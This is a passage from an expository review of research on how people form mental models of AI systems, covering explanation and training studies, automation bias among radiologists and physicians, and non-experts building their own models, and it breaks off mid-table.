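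People also need a way to recognize failures without relying on the system. The WordBot players eventually saw the secret word, and the cellist knew her own bow strokes. Many chatbot users have no such check. Someone who asks a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects every day and never looks anything up may learn which questions get fluent answers but not which get correct ones.

Even a visible failure may not correct a wrong model, since the mood meter's users knew how they felt and still excused its mistakes. Committing to a prediction first probably helps, because it is harder to reinterpret a result after saying what would count against the theory. The Allegheny staff did this when they bet on a family's score before running the tool. They could also change one detail and run it again, as the cellist could with her training examples, to separate causes that usually occur together. Both habits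 work best on a system that stays the same long enough for earlier results to still apply.

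## What can training and explanations teach?

People often keep a wrong mental model of a system even after using it, so designers have tried to teach them directly. They can give a lesson before anyone uses the system, attach an explanation to each output, or show examples of where the system fails. For a spam filter, the lesson might tell Ana which factors the filter scores. The explanation, placed above a junked message, might name the words that counted against it. The examples might be three Portuguese invoices that the filter wrongly junked, so that she expects it to junk others.

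Training and explanations suit different parts of a mental model. Eiband and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of a particular output, the process behind it and how to interact with the system. An explanation attached to one message is mainly about that output, so Ana has to piece the process together from many explanations. A lesson can describe the process, as one did for half of the 62 listeners in the 2012 study of a music recommender, but she then has to remember and apply it. Neither would necessarily show her the error boundary.

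### Four ways to explain a playlist

Commercial recommenders usually keep their explanations short. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested whether simple explanations are best. They gave each of 17 people a personal playlist of up to eight songs, with paper sheets that explained the choices. None of the participants had a background in computer science.

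Each participant had named five artists they wanted to hear. The recommender compared this list with the listening histories of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm and found the 15 users whose tastes overlapped with it most, known as the nearest neighbours. It then picked 20 artists that these neighbours often played and took the 25 most popular songs by each.

To choose among these 500 songs, the program used 100 decision trees based on features such as tempo, loudness and danceability. The trees had learned from 1,500 songs popular with the neighbours and 1,500 popular with people of very different tastes. Each tree learned from a different random selection of these songs, so the trees' predictions could differ. If 93 trees predicted that the participant would like a song, the program's certainty was 93%. The songs with the highest certainty went on the playlist.

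Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness of a sheet called "Why this song?" The soundest version showed four of the program's 100 trees. The medium version showed a single new tree that the researchers had trained to imitate the 100. For the least sound version, they trained a rule that used only one feature, so the sheet might attribute the choice of a song entirely to its danceability. The single tree and the rule approximated the program's choices, but the program used neither.

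The researchers varied completeness by adding or removing information about the rest of the process. Every participant received a full list of the song features the program could use.

| Soundness | Completeness | Reason given for each song | Neighbours shown | Certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
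| High | Low | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the program had recommended it. Each person's score was the number of correct statements they made minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The score also counted their answers to a questionnaire at the end.

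Three of the top four scores came from the group with the most sound and complete explanations, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected these to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Only members of this group correctly described how the program chose songs. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, and the group with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The detailed trees seem to have left people with questions they could not answer. Participants who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others.

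The group with the one-feature rule had the second-highest average score and the best understanding of how the program chose artists, but its members gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. One of them could not understand why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. That member was right to be suspicious, because the program did not choose songs by loudness alone. The group also doubted that its explanations were complete, although it had received every kind of information the study offered. Participants in general did not separate accuracy from completeness, and their ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. A designer who simplifies one part of an explanation until it is false may therefore make people doubt the true parts too.

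Every participant at some point assumed the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One read the list of inputs several times and still asked whether the program used the lyrics. Voices and lyrics matter to listeners, so they may not treat a list that omits these as complete. A plain statement that the program had no information about the singing or the lyrics might have worked better, but Kulesza and colleagues did not test one.

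Three of the groups had four people and the medium group had five, so one attentive listener could have changed the order of the results. Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative. Participants also had the sheets with them while they listened, so their scores partly reflect how well they could read an explanation. The researchers did not test what participants remembered later.

The researchers' suggestion that the detailed trees distracted people from the flow chart looks particularly doubtful. They base it on the fact that participants who saw the trees looked at the chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But half of the participants who saw the trees never received the chart. If the average counts them as zeros, the other half looked at it about 1.6 times on average, slightly more than the low-soundness group.

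### Learning to spot a fake review

Kulesza's participants only had to explain a program's choices. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether lessons help people make better decisions of their own. The study used a program that had learned to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by people who had only imagined a stay, and it was right 86% of the time. The program treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, since people who invent a visit tend to name the city rather than specific places in it.

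Some participants trained by reading a list of guidelines from published research, such as that genuine reviews contain more about the layout of a room and fake ones more superlatives. Others trained by judging ten reviews. After each, they saw the right answer and the program's answer. The ten words that had mattered most to the program appeared in green if they suggested a genuine review and in red if they suggested a fake.

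Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten reviews. One was to pick them at random. Another, an existing method called SP-LIME, tries to cover as many important words as possible. It first gives each word j an importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the word in review i, or zero if it is not among that review's ten highlighted words. It then looks for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the greatest total importance, counting each word only once. A second review full of the same words therefore adds little. Lai's own method applies the finding that people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap. It counts a word only if the word is highlighted in two reviews at least three places apart in the sequence.

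In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 new reviews without any help. Those who had taken a lesson got about 60% right. Every lesson group did better than the untaught group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. Selecting examples carefully had no measurable advantage. Which lesson people took, if any, explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to which lessons worked. The most popular lesson combined guidelines with spaced examples, and 90% of those who took it called it useful, but its advantage over no lesson was not significant (p = 0.10).

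A second experiment gave the combined lesson to another 480 people and varied the help they received with each review. Red and green highlights raised their accuracy to about 70%. Adding the program's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the program's accuracy did not significantly improve on the highlights, although anyone who copied every prediction would have been right about 86% of the time. In a third experiment, everyone saw highlights and half took a lesson. Those who took it did better, so lessons and explanations can add to each other. Highlights and lessons based on BERT helped people less than those based on the simpler program, even though BERT was more accurate, at 91%.

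Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why people learned so little. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered, and seven relied on memory or matching words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." This student had correctly learned that the program treats these words as signs of deception, but not why. Someone who knew why could see that "Chicago" might be a poor clue for a hotel in New York, where a guest who mentions Chicago may be making a specific comparison.

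The lesson could also teach people what the program based its classifications on, but not when to disregard them. More practice would not have helped, because the program happened to classify all of the tutorial examples correctly.

### Examples chosen to show the error boundary

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose examples to teach people when to rely on an AI system. They assumed that someone who faces a new question recalls similar ones from the lesson and does what worked there, or follows old habits if nothing similar comes to mind.

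The algorithm simulates a learner of this kind. At each step, it tries out possible lessons and adds the one that most reduces the simulated learner's errors:

next lesson = the pair (z, γ) that makes L(D + (z, γ)) smallest

Here D is the set of lessons chosen so far, z is a question, γ is how similar another question must be to z for the lesson to apply, and L is the total error of the person and the AI together. If all the questions a lesson applies to call for the same decision, this step-by-step method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of lessons of the same size. The guarantee covers the simulated learner, and real people may learn differently.

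In the experiment, crowd workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They could press a button to let an AI system answer instead, but they did not see its answer first. Mozannar and colleagues simulated the system. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as soccer and music, and made the AI always right on some and always wrong on others.

Fifty people took nine lessons. In each lesson, they answered a question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They studied two examples from either side of the region's edge and a list of typical words, then wrote a rule they could consult during the test. Another 50 saw examples chosen with LIME, the technique behind SP-LIME, without the paired examples or the list. A third group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answers during the test.

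The right rule always had the form "AI is good at soccer" or "AI is bad at music". Only 25 of the 50 people in the first group wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. Some generalized too far and wrote, for example, that the AI was good at "people" when the topic was musicians. This error boundary was unusually simple, so a real one would probably be harder to describe.

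On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer, the taught group averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6. Within the taught group, people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 and those who wrote inaccurate ones scored 53.5. This suggests that accurate rules help, although the people who write them may simply be more careful readers. The untaught group was also a demanding comparison because it could judge the AI's answers directly. The lessons mainly helped people recognize questions they could answer themselves, and on those they scored 67.6, against 57.6 for the untaught group. When they let the AI answer, they did worse than the untaught group (50.7 against 57.8), and even people with accurate rules often did not follow them.

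### Letting a program write the rules

Since half of the learners had missed the rule, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, supplied it. They first recorded how well people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI. An algorithm then searched for regions where a rule such as "use the AI here" would most improve on those habits:

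gain = Σ (error under present habits − error under the rule), over all cases in the region

The search excludes very small and very large regions, and favours those where the same advice is right for most cases. A language model then drafts a description from 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. The algorithm finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. In one example, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first draft left out that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The algorithm then found a busy city street as a counterexample, and the final description specified an "uncongested highway".

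People used these rules to look for traffic lights in blurred photographs. Everyone first read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its performance on different kinds of image. Research on what pathologists want to know about an AI system partly inspired the card's format. The taught group then worked through ten regions. For each one, they judged an image, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw the region's description, the advice and more images from that region. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

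A second experiment used multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5. There were about 50 people in each group.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
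| People with AI, lessons and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people took 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Another group received only practice and feedback, on regions chosen by an older method, and reached 80.4% accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues infer that the gain came from their choice of regions, because this group did not significantly outperform the untaught one. But the two taught groups were only 2.2 points apart, which could easily be chance. The written rules in the lessons may have added little to the practice.

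The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants, so they could seldom gain by ignoring it, and it sometimes wrote in its explanations that it could not tell which answer was right. Advice on each case did not significantly help in either experiment. In the traffic-light task, people given both lessons and advice used the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those given only lessons, but they were no more accurate.

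### Starting from what the user already believes

These courses gave everyone much the same lessons. But Ana needs to learn that the spam filter considers the sender's record, while Ben needs an example that contradicts his theory about attachments. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar's *PPS* (2024) introduces personalized policy summarization, a technique that works out what a person believes before choosing examples. A policy is the rule that determines what a robot does in each situation, and a summary is a small set of examples of the robot's behaviour.

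The technique starts with a list of theories that a user might hold. For a simulated rescue robot with four jobs, the list contains the 24 orders in which the robot could do them. The program gives each theory a probability and quizzes the user about what the robot will do next. It picks the questions whose answers should best reveal which theory the user holds, then uses the answers to update the probabilities.

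It then chooses the examples that should most increase the user's belief in the true theory. Because people can misunderstand an example, the program estimates its effect as

new belief = p × (belief if the user understands the example) + (1 − p) × old belief

where p is the chance of understanding, based on how many quiz questions the user has answered correctly. Suppose a user gives the true theory a probability of 20%, and an example rules out all the others. With p at 0.5, the estimate rises to 60%, not 100%, so the program may need to show further examples.

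Qian and colleagues tested the quizzes on 33 people by describing a robot's goals to them in words and checking whether the program could infer which description they had received. It identified the right description for 12 people on the rescue task and a very similar one for seven more. On a task where a robot had to choose between doors, it was right for only two people and close for 12. This was partly because the descriptions, though true and in plain language, had not produced the intended beliefs. On average, people correctly predicted only about six of the robot's 12 moves on the door task and nine of 12 on the rescue task.

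In the main experiment, 30 university students learned how a robot behaved and then heard that a software update might have changed it. Half of them saw six new examples chosen for them personally, and half saw six generic ones. Both groups took quizzes and then ranked the robot's goals by priority, removed false ones and added missing ones. The group with personalized examples scored 86% on the door task and 88% on the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the other group. It also predicted individual moves better, but Qian and colleagues report a significant improvement only for the questions about goals.

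With 15 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The robots also moved around small grids by fixed rules, which made it possible to list plausible theories in advance. A program with a list of theories about sensors would not have identified the office worker's belief that the manager changed the screen by remote control.

### Trials of AI training at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowd workers, and the teaching lasted at most a few hours. Employers need to know whether training improves real work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 388 employees of a Fortune 500 retailer who all had the same generative AI tool. One group's training presented the AI as a "thought partner". Another group had to follow a structured routine for using it in pairs.

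The training was associated with higher quality among the best documents. The routine was associated with lower quality and far fewer documents than unstructured use, so telling people exactly how to use a tool can be worse than letting them decide. But document quality is an indirect measure of a mental model. Employees who think of AI as a partner may write better because they understand its limits, or because they put more effort into the conversation.

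*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and other research suggesting that the benefits may be greater when physicians also receive AI training. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that the gains from access depend on whether people can write precise prompts and check the output. If so, a course should test both skills.

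Recent studies outside the workplace show how much the choice of test matters. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model being trained. Their average AI literacy score was 55.2, compared with 51.4 for a control group, but participants rated themselves. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) used a more demanding test. Two days after a workshop, school students worked on a science task with a language model, and the researchers checked whether they noticed when a prompt lacked necessary information. The results suggest that short lessons can improve how students use language models. But the study assigned students by class timetable rather than at random, so the classes may already have differed in ability.

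A stronger test of workplace training is under way. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) is a trial at a global bank, registered in August 2026 and due to run until June 2027. It randomly assigns groups of employees to test whether targeted training helps them use their access to generative AI to perform better in a job that depends on relationships with people. If the trained employees do better, the researchers will still need something like a prediction test to find out whether a more accurate mental model was the reason.

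## What does expertise in the work itself change?

Most participants in the training experiments had no special knowledge of the material, but people who use an AI system at work are often experts in the task. They may still know little about the technology, as when a radiologist knows a great deal about lungs and nothing about machine learning. Knowing about machine learning is also different from knowing a particular system. An engineer who can explain how neural networks learn may never have used the hospital's X-ray assistant.

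Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe three mental models that such a person needs. The domain model covers the work itself, including how the data relate to the real world. The information-processing model covers how the AI system turns inputs into recommendations and when these are reliable. Complementarity awareness covers how the person's strengths and weaknesses compare with the system's.

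In their example, an AI system alerts a factory engineer to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She understands that the system is reacting to this pattern. She also knows that the pattern probably means somebody opened a window in winter, which doesn't affect the product, so she confidently overrides the alert. Her decision depends mostly on her domain model. Without understanding the algorithm, she could still have dismissed the alert if the system had shown her the temperature curve, but understanding the algorithm alone would have given her no grounds to do so.

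Holstein and Satzger suggest that each mental model develops from a different kind of information: context about the data, explanations of the system's reasoning, and feedback on how well the person and the system each perform. They did not test these proposals. Their information-processing model also combines general knowledge of machine learning and familiarity with a particular system, although people often have only one of these.

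### Who noticed the wrong insects

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested how domain knowledge affects what people learn from a system's mistakes. They analysed results from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The others were novices who knew little or nothing about insects, and most of them were computing students.

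All participants saw the same 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name and a highlighted area that supposedly showed what an AI classifier had looked at. In fact, an entomologist on the research team had prepared both, and 21 of the names were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others all the wrong ones. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

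Novices trusted the system about equally in either order, and their trust did not change significantly as its accuracy rose or fell. They also greatly overestimated how often it was right. Leaving aside the effect of order, expertise explained about 42% of the variation in the error of people's estimates (F(1, 107) = 76.88). This is probably because novices could not tell when a name was wrong. The highlights probably didn't help, because the entomologist had marked the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it, whether or not the name was correct.

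The experienced participants reacted to the errors, but their reactions depended on when the errors came. Of the 28 who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight reported a slight increase in trust when the system improved, while 11 said they had never trusted it and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

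Both groups of experts saw the same 19 correct names and 21 wrong ones, but those who saw the correct names first gave significantly higher estimates of the system's accuracy. Being able to recognize mistakes did not ensure that they estimated accuracy correctly. Order also influenced the students in the cooking-video experiment, who could all recognize ingredients such as carrots. Nourani and colleagues therefore suggest that novices might respond as the entomologists did if they could judge the errors.

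The experiment shows that an expert can give up on a system early and then disregard evidence that it has improved. The distrustful experts may have been reasonable, though, since a classifier that is wrong more than half the time is of little use to an entomologist. Also, few real systems make all their mistakes in one block.

### What pathologists wanted to know

In medicine, experts often want to know about a system before they see any of its mistakes. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had designed it to optimize.

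The pathologists compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist learns a colleague's standards and how these fit with their own way of making diagnoses. If a colleague is known for giving high grades, the pathologist can allow for that.

An accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors an assistant makes. Suppose two assistants each grade 90 of 100 biopsies correctly, but the first grades the remaining ten too high and the second grades them too low. A pathologist should be more suspicious of severe grades from the first and mild grades from the second, but couldn't know this from the accuracy figures alone.

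*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) also recommends telling pathologists about a system's limitations, its design goal and whether it tends to grade too high or too low. In that experiment, the AI system alone outperformed 10 of the 14 pathologists when they worked unaided, but only 5 when they could see its output. They improved without a training phase, so the experiment can't show how much this information would have added. Interviews can't show this either, because the lessons people like best are not always the ones that help them, as in Lai's study of fake reviews.

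### Are experts protected from bad advice?

If experts can recognize mistakes, they should be better at rejecting a system's bad advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short description, with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others were told it came from an experienced radiologist.

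| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed all eight patients correctly | 13% | 4% |
| Diagnosed half or fewer correctly | 3% | 28% |
| Got every case with wrong advice wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Got every case with wrong advice right | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists did clearly better than the other physicians, but more than a quarter of them gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. They also noticed bad advice more readily, rating its quality 1.00 point lower than that of good advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. Yet wrong advice harmed both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent. The radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

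The radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to distrust and override algorithms. The experiment suggests that such distrust may lower experts' opinions of a system without changing how they use its advice.

Everyone in the experiment received advice on every case, so some of the physicians who got both cases wrong might have made the same mistakes without it. Two cases are also too few to tell whether a person is generally susceptible to bad advice. Radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but Gaube and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

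The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a clearer benefit of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
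|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong assessment in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so those cases alone would have given little reason to think that experience mattered.

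Experts may have this advantage because they can check outputs more easily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. This would also explain why the advantage is limited. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was particularly damaging in two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where X-ray readers are known to miss it.

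### Why experience may not predict who benefits

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no reliable relationship between experience and the benefit of AI. They analysed the work of 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, both with and without an AI system's estimates. A radiologist's error was the difference between their estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The benefit of AI was the reduction in this error:

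benefit = average error without AI − average error with AI

Individual radiologists' benefit from AI ranged from −1.3 points to 1.4. Yu and colleagues tried to predict it from years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. They used all three to divide the radiologists into a group predicted to benefit more and a group predicted to benefit less. The first group gained 0.07 points on average and the second gained 0.09. A perfect prediction would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36.

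Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably gain more from it either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each additional point of error without AI seemed to add about 0.36 points of benefit. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who misjudges several X-rays through bad luck will probably do better when she sees them with AI, even if the AI is useless, since her bad luck is unlikely to recur.

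The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered much more. When it was within 20 points of the reference probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3), but such extreme cases were rare. Estimates that were too high tended to do more harm than those that were too low by the same amount. This supports the pathologists' view that the direction of a system's errors is worth knowing, but Yu and colleagues warn that their analysis can't establish why the direction mattered.

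These results may be compatible with Dratsch's. Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of all the AI's estimates, good and bad. If experienced radiologists lose less from bad estimates but also gain less from good ones, their average benefit could be the same as that of less experienced radiologists.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, found that expertise did not always help examiners recognize good advice. When the AI's suggestion was correct, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI had supported their first answer (p = 0.042 for both differences).

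### Newer trials with language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

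Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained errors, so if the loss came entirely from those, it was about 28 points on each of them. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

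The trial shows that medical knowledge and a course on AI together did not prevent overreliance. It can't show whether either reduced overreliance, because all the participants were physicians who had taken the course.

A simulation published in September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had a better way of separating overreliance from ordinary mistakes. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the physicians couldn't see its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the assistant without being influenced by it.

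When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnoses agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they had not. Much of the apparent overreliance may therefore have been errors that the physicians would have made anyway. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant improved physicians' diagnoses. They listed a correct diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

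Neither trial compared more expert physicians with less expert ones. A 2026 simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared 20 doctors at two stages of specialist training. The more advanced trainees' odds of being misled by wrong AI estimates were about a tenth of the others' (odds ratio 0.09). With so few trainees, the true effect could be considerably smaller. The trainees read written descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves, so the study didn't test the visual skill that radiologists spend years developing.

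### When the system knows better

Complementarity awareness requires a person to recognize when the system's judgment is better than their own, as well as when it is wrong. Physicians seem to find this difficult. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score on written cases of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources alone, while the model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

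The physicians may have ignored good answers or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. Either way, they had access to a model that diagnosed more accurately than they did and gained little from it. Their medical expertise helped them form their own diagnoses, but it gave them no direct information about how often the model's would be better. To learn that, they would have needed to compare both sets of diagnoses with the correct ones over many cases.

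An older study suggests that a computer's advice can make even the best experts perform worse. In a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, described in *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid for detecting cancer. The aid increased the share of relatively easy cancers that the 44 weaker readers found by 1.6 percentage points. But the six strongest readers' detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points when they used it. The estimate for such a small group is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7 points), but it is a reason not to assume that experts will simply ignore a system that has nothing to add.

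### Experts who build their own models

The physicians and entomologists used systems that other people had built. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) studied people who built models for their own work or hobbies, using interviews with 14 builders and 10 professional consultants and a survey of another 98 builders. None of the builders had a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or AI, but most were trained software engineers. Most also knew their subject well. When builders worked with consultants, the builders took the lead in interpreting the data and deciding which information might matter.

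Despite this knowledge, they made basic mistakes about learning systems. Almost all treated the percentage of correct answers as the only measure of success, and some put a model into use as soon as that figure looked good. None of the builders mentioned the risk that a model can get a high score by learning accidental details of its training examples and then fail on new ones. All 14 builders interviewed were confident that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did.

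When a model performed badly, most builders added more data. None had ever tried removing or simplifying features. One software engineer spent a week on features, saw no improvement and concluded that a "feature is useless". The engineer's programming skill was enough to change the model, but not to work out why the changes had no effect. A botanist planned to detect whether plants were healthy from videos, assuming that a program could learn from the same data that biologists use. That may be true, but a botanist's ability to see something in a video doesn't show that a program can learn to see it.

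The consultants began with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so that they would know what had caused a failure. They spent up to two months working out whether a problem was suitable for machine learning. After a model went into use, they watched it for weeks to see whether it worked. They also needed other people's expertise, since someone who understands the algorithm may not know which mistakes will matter. They checked each step with specialists in the subject, and one consultant interviewed several levels of a company's management to find out how people would use the results.

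Accuracy was enough for these builders, who were judging their own work, but the pathologists wanted to know more about an unfamiliar system that might affect their patients. The consultants said that clients trusted a model more when they had helped build it. Taking part may give people a better understanding of a model, but it can also make them less critical.

### What domain expertise leaves untouched

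Domain expertise mainly helps people judge individual outputs. It also helps them notice what the system has not taken into account, such as an open window or, at the Allegheny hotline, a custody battle. With enough cases, people can learn part of the error boundary from such judgments. This requires no structural model of the system, and nothing in these studies suggests that domain expertise provides one. The Allegheny staff understood families well but were still wrong about how some facts affected the score.

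Experts need evidence beyond their own expertise to judge how reliable a system is overall and when to prefer its answer to their own. The entomologists could recognize the wrong names, but their estimates of the system's accuracy depended on which names they saw first. They could have estimated it better by keeping a running count of right and wrong names, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Novices could not tell which names were wrong, so somebody else would have had to keep the count for them.

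## Does a sounder model help people personalize and correct an agent?

Listeners know within seconds whether a song suits them, but recognizing a bad recommendation isn't enough to know how to get better ones. Understanding how the system works might help, and Kulesza and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment to test whether it does.

### A radio station that listeners could steer

Their recommender, AuPair, worked like an internet radio station. A listener named an artist, such as Patti Smith, and AuPair played music by similar artists from a library of about 36,000 songs. The listener could rate each song from one to five or say what was wrong with it, for example that it was too mellow. They could also set rules for the whole station, such as preferring garage rock or never playing songs from the 1980s.

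Most of these rules changed what AuPair treated as similar. It grouped artists by the words people used to describe them, so a preference for "garage rock" gave that phrase more weight and moved the search towards artists described that way. A ban on the 1980s instead removed that decade's songs from the search.

All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the system worked. They learned what AuPair could extract from a recording, where the descriptive words came from, and how it decided which words mattered. For this it used tf-idf, a standard measure that favours words used often about one artist and seldom about others. A common version is

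weight = (how often the word describes the artist) × log(number of artists ÷ number of artists the word describes)

AuPair's library had about 5,300 artists. Suppose "oldies" describes 1,060 of them and "Merseybeat" only 53. If people use both words equally often about a certain band, "Merseybeat" counts almost three times as much, because log(5,300/53) is 4.6 and log(5,300/1,060) is 1.6. A listener who knows this can infer that "Merseybeat" will steer the station better. The lesson met Kieras's standard because it was specific enough for people to work out what to do.

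Participants then used AuPair as they liked for five days. Kulesza and colleagues asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations.

Listeners who had the lesson still scored well above the others after five days (p < 0.001). Using the system without the lesson had made the others more confident but had not significantly improved their scores.

### Did the taught listeners get better music?

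Only the listener can judge a personal radio station, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether adjusting the system had been worth the effort. They then checked whether the answers were related to having received the lesson, to the soundness of each person's mental model at the end, or to how much that model had improved over the five days. They also used the program's logs.

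| Relationship tested | Result |
|---|---|
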